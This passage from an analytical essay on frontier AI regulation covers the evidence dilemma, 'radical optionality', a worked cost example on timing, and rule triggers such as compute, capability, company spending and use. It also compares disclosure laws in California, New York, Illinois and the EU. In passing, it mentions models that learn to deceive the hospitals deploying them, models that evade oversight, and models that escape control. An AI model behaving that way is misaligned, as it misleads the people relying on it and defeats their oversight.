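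A high standard of proof can prevent lawmakers from ever getting the evidence they need. Suppose they refuse to require any disclosure until somebody proves that models are dangerous. The proof, if it exists, is in the developers' files, and the developers have no duty to open them. The lawmakers then see no proof and require no disclosure, and they may not realize that their own decision is keeping the evidence from them.

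Even published research can mislead a government that relies only on what is already known. *Pitfalls* argues that researchers study what is easy to measure. For instance, a developer can readily train a model not to insult a demographic group, while subtler associations remain in its choice of words. The industry also does or pays for much of the research. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organizations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

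The paper compares current calls for evidence with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used scientific doubt to delay regulation. It quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later concluded that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison is a reason to check who benefits from a delay, but it doesn't show that those who want more evidence about AI are wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, give an argument about statistics whose merit doesn't depend on who makes it.

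More usefully, the paper separates substantive rules from what it calls process regulation, which governs how developers work and includes information duties. Poor scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but the paper argues that it is a reason to start process regulation, because these rules produce the missing knowledge at little cost.

*Pitfalls* lists fifteen goals of this kind, including registration of frontier models, internal and independent risk assessments, monitoring after release, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By its count, the European Union fully met nine of them in February 2025, and the United States met one, by having a government AI safety institute. The count predates the state laws in California and New York.

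The claim that process rules impose almost no burden is convincing for registration and basic reporting, but weaker for goals further down the list of fifteen, some of which go well beyond paperwork. An independent risk assessment requires giving outside experts access to a valuable model. Another goal would let courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors, so a company with unusual methods might have to defend them before a judge. That would put pressure on the product itself.

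Among academic work, *Pitfalls* mainly criticizes *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others. They argued that lawmakers should require a high standard of evidence about risks before adopting a "highly committal policy" to address them. *Pitfalls* calls their four proposed milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, too vague to be useful. It also complains that the article did not disclose the business affiliations of five of the seventeen.

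Their later position is closer to that of their critics. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) say in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science*, that policy must rest on evidence and help to produce it. They suggest that when experts disagree about a risk, policymakers can treat the disagreement as a prompt to gather evidence faster, which is nearly the opposite of treating it as a reason to do nothing. Stanford HAI's summary of the article, *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, adds that policymakers can help scientists form a consensus, including on what remains uncertain.

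Both groups would now accept an information duty on fairly weak evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarizes where AI researchers from many countries agree, says that reporting by frontier developers would greatly help research on AI risks. Researchers would be the first to use the data, so their support is unsurprising, but they are also well placed to know what is missing. The two groups still disagree about how much proof should come before a costly substantive duty, and *Pitfalls* itself accepts that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone one.

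### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, propose that governments avoid overregulating for now while quickly building the ability to regulate well, an approach they call "radical optionality". Rinehart would keep the option to regulate by waiting, but Winter and Bullock think an unprepared government doesn't really have that option, since it can't regulate competently at short notice.

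Their argument needs four assumptions:

1. Within ten years, there is a real possibility of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology with such power and obvious military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
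4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't start when the technology arrives.

They don't defend the first assumption, and a reader who rejects it has little reason to accept the program. They support the third with an analogy to nuclear weapons. Even people who think governments overregulated nuclear power don't want private citizens to buy warheads. The fourth most distinguishes their position from ordinary waiting, because hiring experts, setting up secure channels for sensitive data and learning to test models all take time, even if a legislature can vote quickly.

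Winter and Bullock therefore argue that governments should begin now by requiring developers to publish some information and report more sensitive facts in confidence, then add audits later. They also want governments to protect whistleblowers, test models themselves, support independent testers, and set voluntary security standards to keep spies from stealing models. Governments should also hire far more technical staff, they argue. Britain's AI Security Institute has roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock consider even that much too little. They think Congress should not broadly preempt state laws until it has a federal approach to replace them.

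Most of this would cost developers little. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden, and later abandoned, would have required about five companies to email the government once every few months. The "radical" part is that governments would spend almost without limit on preparation. Winter and Bullock argue that even a 5% chance of improving the outcome of such a transition would repay the cost many times over. That reasoning helps less with choosing between measures, because almost any project passes the test if the stakes are large enough, and the skilled people needed to carry out all of them are scarce.

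Critics can object that the program is convenient for industry. Future of Life Institute's *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*, a podcast interview with Bullock, devotes a chapter to this concern. Winter and Bullock report that the companies covered by the proposed federal rule did not oppose its basic idea, and that some leading developers have asked for audits. Companies may welcome such measures because they are sensible, or because they postpone stricter ones. Winter and Bullock answer that people who want strict rules should support the program anyway, because it improves on the present situation and far more sweeping proposals have no realistic chance of passing soon. This is persuasive as long as passing a modest law, such as a reporting duty, doesn't make legislators feel that they have dealt with AI and leave them less willing to pass a stronger one.

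Libertarian critics have the opposite worry, that an agency with new powers may look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock accept that this could happen and rely on elected bodies to supervise the agencies. They also leave wider emergency powers out of their list because they take the risk of government abuse seriously.

The program's most serious gap is that it doesn't say when a government should use what it has built. Winter and Bullock would have the government act if regulation clearly becomes necessary to deal with "some intolerable risk to public safety or national security", but they don't say how much evidence would make the need clear. Bullock (2026), a shorter version of the argument, concedes that people may disagree about when that moment has come. A reader commenting on the piece at AI Frontiers said that deciding when to exercise the option was the harder problem. Officials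 would face the evidence dilemma again, though with better information and more skill.

If-then rules, which Winter and Bullock mention, could fill part of the gap. They take effect only when a specified event occurs. For example, a law could require an agency to lower a threshold after a certain test result. Lawmakers decide in advance when the rule will apply, but they can't do this for a danger that nobody has thought of yet.

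### An invented example of timing

A calculation with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that a severe risk is real, and that it would cause 100 units of harm if nobody acted. If regulators never adopt a rule, the expected loss is 0.3 × 100 = 30 units.

Lawmakers have four other choices. They can pass a broad rule now, which costs 15 whether or not the risk is real and prevents 30% of the harm. They can wait and, if the risk appears, pass a hurried rule that costs 5 and prevents 40%. They can impose an information duty now at a cost of 1 and, if the risk appears, pass a better-informed rule that costs 5 and prevents 70%. Or they can pass a targeted rule now at a cost of 5, which prevents 80% of the harm if it targets the right danger and none otherwise.

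| Choice | Expected loss if the harm is 100 | Expected loss if the harm is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No rule at any time | 30 | 300 |
| Broad rule now | 15 + 0.3 × 70 = 36 | 225 |
| Wait | 0.3 × (5 + 60) = 19.5 | 181.5 |
| Information duty, then a rule | 1 + 0.3 × (5 + 30) = 11.5 | 92.5 |
| Targeted rule now, 90% odds of correct aim | 5 + 0.3 × 28 = 13.4 | 89 |
| Targeted rule now, 50% odds of correct aim | 5 + 0.3 × 60 = 23 | 185 |

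At a harm of 100, the broad rule is worse than doing nothing, because society bears its cost even in the 70% of cases where the risk isn't real. Waiting avoids that cost, as the real-options argument implies. The information duty does better still, and would be worth its cost even if it only raised the share of harm averted by the later rule from 40% to just over 43%.

At a harm of 1,000, an early rule with 90% odds of correct aim does better than starting with the information duty, with an expected loss of 89 rather than 92.5. The cost of the rules hardly matters at this scale, so the choice depends mostly on how much harm each one averts. On average, the early rule averts 72% of the harm, and starting with the information duty averts 70%. The early rule becomes the better choice once the harm exceeds about 417. But if the odds of correct aim are below 87.5%, the early rule averts less than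 70% on average, and starting with the information duty is better however large the harm.

Delay can also make the early rule the better choice. Suppose the harm is 100 again, but the information takes so long to arrive that the later rule averts 60% of the harm instead of 70%. The expected loss from gathering information first rises to 14.5, compared with 13.4 for the early rule.

A slow legislature has a larger effect. If it has only an even chance of passing the later rule after the risk appears, the expected loss is 21.25 for information first and 24.75 for waiting. The expected loss for the early rule is still 13.4, because that rule is already law. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about when to regulate, because only one of them thinks Congress would respond promptly to a clear warning.

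Lawmakers can also pass the targeted rule and the information duty together, then use the information to replace the rule if they aimed it badly. If the rule has a 90% chance of being aimed correctly, the combination comes to about 12.5 at a harm of 100, slightly worse than the information duty alone. At a harm of 1,000 it comes to about 69, much better than either measure alone. That advantage depends on whether the legislature is willing to replace a rule it has already passed.

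## Choosing what the rule applies to

In the timing example, an early targeted rule was worth passing only if lawmakers had a good chance of targeting the right danger. They target a rule mainly by choosing its trigger, the condition that determines what the rule applies to. Laws and proposals for frontier AI have relied on four main kinds of trigger: the compute used to make a model, what the model can do in tests, how big its developer is, and what people use it for.

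### Training compute

To apply a compute trigger, a regulator needs one number per model. The best-known threshold is in *Article 51* of the EU AI Act. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the Act's stricter class, models with systemic risk.

Developers usually know in advance that they will cross a compute threshold, because they plan large training runs carefully and set aside the computing resources beforehand. Recital 112 of the EU AI Act, an explanatory paragraph that the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, gives them two weeks to notify the AI Office once they cross the threshold or learn that they will. No other trigger gives a regulator such early warning about a particular model.

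American lawmakers have mostly set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. President Biden's executive order used that figure, as did the export rules his administration issued in its last days and SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny and calls it a key advantage that smaller training runs avoid the burden.

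The EU set its threshold, 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute, to capture the most advanced models, which came from a handful of companies at the time, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Many more models have since crossed it. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI models, lists 33 publicly disclosed models above the threshold and another 22 that might be. The 33 come from a dozen developers, including the Saudi oil company Aramco. Only two have an estimate above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the true counts are higher by now.

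Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 figure could be as low as 10 if investment stalls, or as high as 80 if AI proves lucrative and many companies compete. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expected 45 to 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above 10^25. They warn that these are not counts of legally covered models. Some developers will never offer their models in Europe or America, while the law may also cover companies that modify someone else's model.

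The counts rise because the largest training runs keep growing. Epoch puts that growth at 4.6 times a year, so a threshold set at the frontier today will be a factor of ten behind it in about eighteen months (log 10 ÷ log 4.6 ≈ 1.5 years). In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Epoch's first count of models above 10^23 FLOP, it found 81, with another 86 possible. By May 2025 there were at least 324, and fewer than half of them were notable by Epoch's criteria.

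Kumar and Manning also consider a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with little upward trend. But to apply it, a regulator has to find out the size of the largest run, which its developer may want to keep secret. Smaller developers also can't tell whether the rule will apply to them until they know how large their rivals' training runs are.

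Even a fixed compute threshold requires a definition of which compute to count. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, lists some of the choices, including whether to count compute used to generate training data with existing models, whether a run that fails and restarts from a saved copy counts twice, and whether running a model that keeps learning after release is a form of training. The EU has decided the first of these in a recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, that includes synthetic data generation as well as fine-tuning before deployment. American states could make different choices from one another, so the law could cover a model in one state but not in a neighboring one.

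Outsiders can't easily check how much compute was used to train a model. Where developers publish too little, Epoch often infers compute from benchmark scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it used Anthropic's remarks about cost to estimate a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 operations, so the model may have barely crossed the European threshold or come right up to the American one. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that developers do not necessarily track the figure, so they may not know it exactly themselves.

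This leaves room for developers to count their compute in ways that keep them below the threshold. Toner and Fist compare compute thresholds to the American rule that financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large payments into smaller ones. They expect developers to have a strong reason to do something similar if stringent duties begin at the threshold. A developer can also stay below it openly by building on someone else's model. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a large one, can give comparable capabilities for much less compute.

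### When capability comes from somewhere else

Compute triggers rely on the link between a model's capability and the amount of pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. For several years, more pretraining produced more capable models in a fairly predictable way. Developers have since found other ways to improve models.

Developers can improve a model by doing more post-training, the training that follows pretraining. This includes reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for good answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that when compute thresholds first appeared, the standard view was that pretraining took about 99% of a model's training compute. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated that post-training used 10% to 20%, and it contributed more to the improvement in models than that share suggests.

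The other is reasoning at run time. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers, and on many tasks it does better with more compute per question. The same model, with the same training compute, can therefore be weak or strong depending on how much the user spends. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) observes that existing thresholds count only training compute.

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto. The small version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

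GPT-5 broke the pattern more visibly. Each earlier GPT model had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that another such step would have taken about 10^27 operations. But according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training. Epoch's list puts GPT-4.5 at roughly 6.4 × 10^25 operations. If both estimates are right, GPT-5 was below the American threshold when it came out.

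*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her claim is probably too strong. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6, once it had learned how to scale up post-training. And although compute no longer ranks the leading models well, it still separates most of them from the thousands of models far below. However, lawmakers want to set their threshold near the top, where compute is least informative.

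In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) gives regulators three options if pretraining stops being the main source of progress.

Regulators can seek more transparency. If too many companies reach the frontier for regulators to watch each one, regulators can instead watch the methods companies use to make progress, because there are probably fewer methods than companies.

Policymakers can look for a new bottleneck to replace pretraining compute. A law might apply to developers who train on sensitive biological data. It might also count all compute, including at run time. Cloud providers would then report any customer who used far more compute to run a model than its developer had used to train it. Caputo admits that this would be intrusive, because somebody would have to find out what the customer was doing, and that it would fail if dangerous uses needed little compute.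 He has less hope for controls on research ideas, since the Chinese company DeepSeek replicated o1 within a few months.

Governments can instead build their own capacity, with more expertise and with automated tests cheap enough to run on many models. Caputo worries that a government able to monitor AI use in detail could abuse that ability.

More transparency and more capacity would help a regulator no matter what triggers the rule. But only a new bottleneck could replace the compute threshold, and each of Caputo's candidates looks harder to measure, or easier to avoid, than pretraining compute was.

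### Tested capability

Lawmakers could name the dangerous ability itself instead of using a proxy. Article 51 already does something similar. It puts a model in the systemic-risk class if evaluations show that it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The European Commission can also designate a model that is below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria for this decision, including the number of parameters, the size of the data set, and the kinds of input and output the model handles.

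Unlike a count of operations, a capability trigger can cover a small, dangerous model and exempt a large, harmless one. But Caputo expects the 10^25-operation threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests. The AI Office can't test every general-purpose model, and the threshold gives it a definite cutoff.

The regulator also has to trust the test results, and current tests are not very reliable. Ball and Ramakrishnan have an objection that better tests would not resolve. They think the main purpose of a frontier law, for now, is to help society find out which properties of a model are dangerous. If the law applies only to models with those properties, someone must have identified them before the law can help. Dangerous abilities are also likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess, so a duty to protect a model from theft might begin too late.

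A capability trigger gives developers a reason not to look for the capability, since that is the easiest way to avoid the rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this incentive especially harmful because the public depends on large developers for most of what it knows about their models. They would still consider a trigger for models that clearly show a highly dangerous ability. This seems sensible as an addition to another trigger, because the other trigger would already oblige the developer to look for such abilities.

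How quickly a capability trigger becomes outdated depends on its wording. By the figures Anthropic cited in 2024, the best scores on the GPQA science test had roughly doubled in under a year. A trigger set halfway between the old and new best scores would have covered no models at the start of that period and the leading ones by the end, and the rest would soon have followed. A trigger that compares models with the most advanced ones, as the EU's definition does, keeps up with the frontier but stops covering older models. Wording that describes the harm, such as "can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen", should last longest because the danger stays the same when models improve, but it is also the hardest to test.

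### The developer's size or spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the company the trigger. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They count five to ten American firms at the frontier. (Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy after co-writing the paper.)

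Their main argument is that companies change more slowly than models do. With GPT-5, for example, the compute for OpenAI's flagship model fell, but Epoch projected that the company's spending on research compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A $1 billion trigger would have covered OpenAI throughout.

They also point to dangers that don't come from any single model. A developer might guard an important algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might own one model that acts skillfully on its own but knows no dangerous biology, and a weaker model that does know some. The two together might be intolerable even if each is tolerable alone. A rule about models could miss these dangers, whereas a rule about the company can cover how it handles everything it builds.

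A company trigger also avoids the tedious legal question of when a modified model becomes a new one. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and adjust their models. Under an entity-based law, a developer could report at regular intervals on whatever it was training, storing or deploying, whether or not any of it counted as a new model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare a widely used AI system to a bank's financial product. They see it as more like that than like a drug, because its developer needs to monitor it continuously. A financial product can become risky overnight if the bank behind it fails, so American law supervises the bank. The law regulates drugs one by one, because a drug that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous through its maker's later actions.

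To apply the trigger, a regulator needs a company's accounts, which are more familiar to officials than training logs. The sample wording still requires some judgment, because it counts only research whose "express or foreseeable aim" is a model with broad, humanlike abilities. A company such as Google would have to separate that research from the rest of its AI work. A company might also split its spending among subsidiaries to avoid the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that the split would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier.

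They expect an entity trigger to need fewer updates than a compute threshold. This is probably true, but the difference may be smaller than they suggest. Epoch says investment in the largest training run has roughly tripled each year, or grown tenfold in about 25 months, compared with 18 months for compute. If smaller developers' budgets grew at close to that pace, a fixed $1 billion threshold would also begin to cover companies well behind the frontier. Fewer companies can raise that much than can pay for one large training run, so the number covered should stay manageable for longer than under a compute threshold.

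The more serious problem is that the trigger can miss people who obtain dangerous capabilities without spending much. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that whatever the leading models can do will probably be easy to get, without restrictions, within a year, because open models that run on a personal computer follow so closely. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect the gap to shrink. Its model assumes diminishing returns to training compute, so developers with small budgets gradually catch up. A small firm that distills a leading model, or a user who downloads an open one and strips out its safeguards, may then have the same dangerous capability while spending almost nothing.

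Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this could happen and admit they have no very good answer for risky systems behind the frontier. They say the largest developers would still pose special risks, and that governments should make infrastructure more resistant to attack. Strict limits on who may possess a capable model could threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation.

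Even so, if a dangerous capability appears first at a large company and copies take most of a year to spread, a law that makes the company report it gives everyone else some months to prepare. A duty to build safeguards does less against copies, because one company's safeguards don't restrain a model on someone else's computer. So copying weakens an entity trigger less when the trigger imposes an information duty than when it imposes a substantive one, such as building safeguards.

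### What people use it for

Many companies that oppose broad AI laws would rather have lawmakers regulate applications. Liz O'Bagy of TechNet, a technology industry group, makes this case in Colorado Politics' *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress's court*. She argues that a system that drafts emails doesn't deserve the same scrutiny as one that influences decisions in health care or defense, and that agencies that know each sector can adapt the rules to it. But she also wants stronger testing and security expectations for the most advanced models, especially those with implications for national security.

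The argument for regulating uses of AI is convincing when a rule covers a specific decision, such as whether a bank grants a loan. The regulator needs to know where the bank uses AI and what happens to applicants, but not how the model was trained. Categories such as lending, hiring and medical care also go out of date slowly, because they are much older than AI.

A general-purpose model has no single use, though, and legislators who try to list its uses can end up covering nearly everything. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. Its framework has appeared in at least a dozen states. The bill would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that make decisions with a material effect on access to jobs, insurance, education and other services. It defined "decision" so loosely that a company might have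 needed an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad. The bill exempted small businesses but would still have covered a very large number of ordinary employers.

Rules on how models are used also apply to the wrong people for some dangers. If a model has learned in training to deceive people, the hospital that deploys it can't detect or fix this, and may itself be deceived. Someone who wants to use a model for an attack will ignore a requirement to file an impact assessment.

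China's experience suggests that rules for particular uses of AI may need to be supplemented as the technology becomes more general. According to Caputo, China's earlier AI rules mostly governed particular applications, such as recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. In 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, the government issued measures that also cover how developers train generative models and what data they use.

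Participants in Toner and Fist's workshops discussed a trigger based on how many people use a model, much as EU law singles out online platforms with very many users. This trigger needs only a user count, and it suits a danger that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe: an attack on a model that hundreds of millions of people rely on could disrupt many other systems. It would miss a dangerous model with few users, including one that its developer runs only internally.

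### The case for a wide rule

Each of these triggers leaves something out, which some people see as a reason not to write a narrow rule at all. Parson's argument for controlling a risky technology broadly at first supports a wide rule. The state legislators behind bills like HB 1709 also support a wide rule, though their main concern is how AI treats people who apply for jobs, loans or insurance.

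Ball and Ramakrishnan criticize use rules because legislators can't foresee how people will use a general model. A statute that names biological weapons and cyberattacks has the same weakness, because legislators can't foresee every way a model will cause harm either. Caputo concedes that watching a select group of companies or models would not be enough if small models became capable of serious harm or the sources of risk became very hard to predict.

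Narrow thresholds also change what companies do. If expensive duties begin at 10^26 operations, a developer has a reason to stop just below that threshold, build on somebody else's model, or choose methods whose operations aren't counted. Developers couldn't avoid a rule that applied to everybody in these ways.

Frontier rules mostly don't cover the harms AI is already causing, such as fraud, harm to children, and the discrimination and disinformation that Toner and Fist warn about. A swindler who wants to fake a voice, or an abuser who wants to fake a picture, doesn't need the most advanced model. A law that covers only catastrophic harm does nothing for their victims, and for many voters these harms are the reason to regulate AI.

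The usual reply is that separate laws can cover these harms. Caputo describes frontier rules as a layer on top of sectoral ones. Housing and consumer protection agencies deal with bias and exploitation, while frontier rules deal with dangers that only the most advanced models pose. The EU AI Act combines both layers in a single statute. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that identity fraud and distributing child sexual abuse material are already crimes, whatever tools the criminal uses.

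This reply is right about design. A duty to test whether models can help with pathogens and a duty to treat loan applicants fairly concern different companies and need different experts, and putting them in one rule improves neither. But the reply shows only that separate laws could work. A legislature may pass the frontier law and never pass the others. Congress could also combine a narrow frontier statute with broad preemption, displacing state laws on discrimination or children's safety without replacing them. O'Bagy, for instance, wants a national framework partly to prevent a "tangled thicket" of state rules. People who defend a narrow rule by pointing to other laws therefore have a reason to protect those laws in the rule's text.

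The argument that companies will sidestep a narrow rule is weaker than it looks, because they can also ignore a broad one. Kumar and Manning warn that if governments underestimate how many models a threshold covers, they may not build enough capacity to enforce it. A regulator with a small technical staff can study ten companies closely, but with ten thousand it can do little more than collect forms. Companies also have little reason to avoid a threshold if crossing it only means filing a short report.

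The argument from unknown dangers is harder to answer, but it calls for covering many harms, which a law can do without covering many companies. For example, a law could require a few large developers to report any major new capability, even one nobody had thought to list. SB 1047 moved in this direction by defining "critical harms" partly by their size, as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

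Lawmakers can also combine triggers. SB 1047 required both 10^26 operations and, after an amendment, $100 million in compute costs, so that cheaper computing would not bring in small developers. Requiring both tests narrows a rule, but would not have brought in o1-mini. The EU requires only one of its tests to be met, so the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest another combination, in which training a single model above 10^26 operations would bring the whole company under the law.

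| Trigger | Information the regulator needs | Main error | Expected life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute line | Operations used in training, and a definition of what counts | Misses small models that reason well; later catches many ordinary ones | A few years at most |
| Compute relative to the largest run | The same, plus the size of the largest run | Drops older models that are still dangerous | Long, while compute still tracks capability |
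| Tested capability | Reliable test results for each model | Misses what nobody tested for | About a year for a fixed score; longer for a described harm |
| Developer's spending | Company accounts, with AI research separated out | Misses small firms, copied models and modified open ones | Several years, if the amount rises |
| Use | Where organizations use AI, and for what | Covers many harmless uses; misses dangers that arise in training | Decades for old categories such as lending; short for lists of new uses |

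## Getting information from developers

Developers hold most of the facts that a regulator needs to apply these triggers. A government can get those facts by reading what a company publishes, requiring confidential reports, hearing from employees, requiring audits, testing the models itself, or placing evaluators in the company's offices. More intrusive methods generally reveal more, but they cost more and expose more secrets that need protecting.

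### From government measurement to company disclosure

Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) that governments should measure AI themselves. They thought ordinary lawmaking was too slow for the technology. If officials continuously tracked what AI systems could do and how they affected society, they could notice a harmful system or a major new capability early. A government can do much of this without a developer's permission, but only for models the developer has released.

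By 2024 the leading companies rarely published their most advanced research, so this limit mattered more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the Carnegie paper on regulating companies, had disagreed about SB 1047. After the veto they found that they agreed about transparency and made a joint proposal in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They warned that if the public doesn't know what companies are building, it might pass "clueless laws" or fail to act when it should.

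Kokotajlo and Ball wanted developers to tell the public when they first observed a major new capability, even in an unfinished model, without explaining how they achieved it. A federal institute could make the announcement to keep the company anonymous. Developers would also publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, along with their safety cases, with the sensitive parts removed. Because the purpose of publishing safety cases was to let outside scientists find mistakes in them, regulators would not have to approve them. Finally, they proposed whistleblower protections based on the final version of SB 1047.

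Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* followed in July 2025 with a proposal closer to a bill. It would cover only the largest developers, those with around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. These developers would have to publish a safety framework and system cards and certify that they were following the framework. Lying about their compliance would be illegal. Anthropic opposed rigid government standards because testing methods go out of date within months. It also wanted disclosure to be a legal duty, so that companies could not withdraw their voluntary disclosures as models became more powerful.

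Anthropic claimed that disclosure could help give policymakers "the evidence they need to determine if further regulation is warranted". This is plausible for test results, which can show that a model has a dangerous skill, but less plausible for frameworks, because a framework records only what a company intends to do, and a careless company can write a good one.

### What four laws require

California acted first, with its Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the bill adopts key elements of the expert report that Governor Newsom requested.

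New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but complained that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then replaced the text with one much closer to California's, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

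Illinois passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law built on the same template.

The European Union's duties cover many more companies. Every provider of a general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, try to break their safeguards, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic-language news report, adds that an open license does not exempt a systemic-risk model. Providers can show that they comply through a voluntary code of practice,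 which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | European Union, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds as California | All providers of general-purpose models; extra duties for systemic-risk models, presumed above 10^25 |
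| What they disclose | Safety framework, report on each new model, summaries of risk from internal use, critical incidents | The same, plus owners and contacts | The same as New York, plus an annual independent audit | Technical documents, training-content summary; for systemic-risk models, also risk work and serious incidents |
| To whom | The public; Office of Emergency Services | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The public; the state emergency agency; the attorney general | The EU's AI Office; firms that build on the model; partly the public |
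| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties a year later | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |

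All three states also require a developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Their compute threshold includes compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run.

The revenue threshold addresses the objection that paperwork would overwhelm small firms. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million only has to publish a short notice with each new model, covering details such as supported languages and intended uses, and report critical incidents. In all three acts, the penalty for hiding a critical incident applies only to large developers. A start-up that had raised billions of dollars but sold almost nothing would count as small, although Anthropic's alternative test, based on spending, would have covered it. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings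 that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and that it may then need to pass another law.

The state penalties are tiny relative to the largest companies' revenue. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, or 0.005% of revenue, while the European fine could reach $600 million, or 3%.

### Safety frameworks and system cards

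Published documents are the least intrusive source of information. SB 53 requires a large developer's published framework to cover ten subjects, including the capability levels at which the developer thinks a model could cause a catastrophe, the safeguards it applies at those levels, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it handles the risk that models used by its own staff will evade oversight.

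A single incident counts as "catastrophic" here only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve a model that gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

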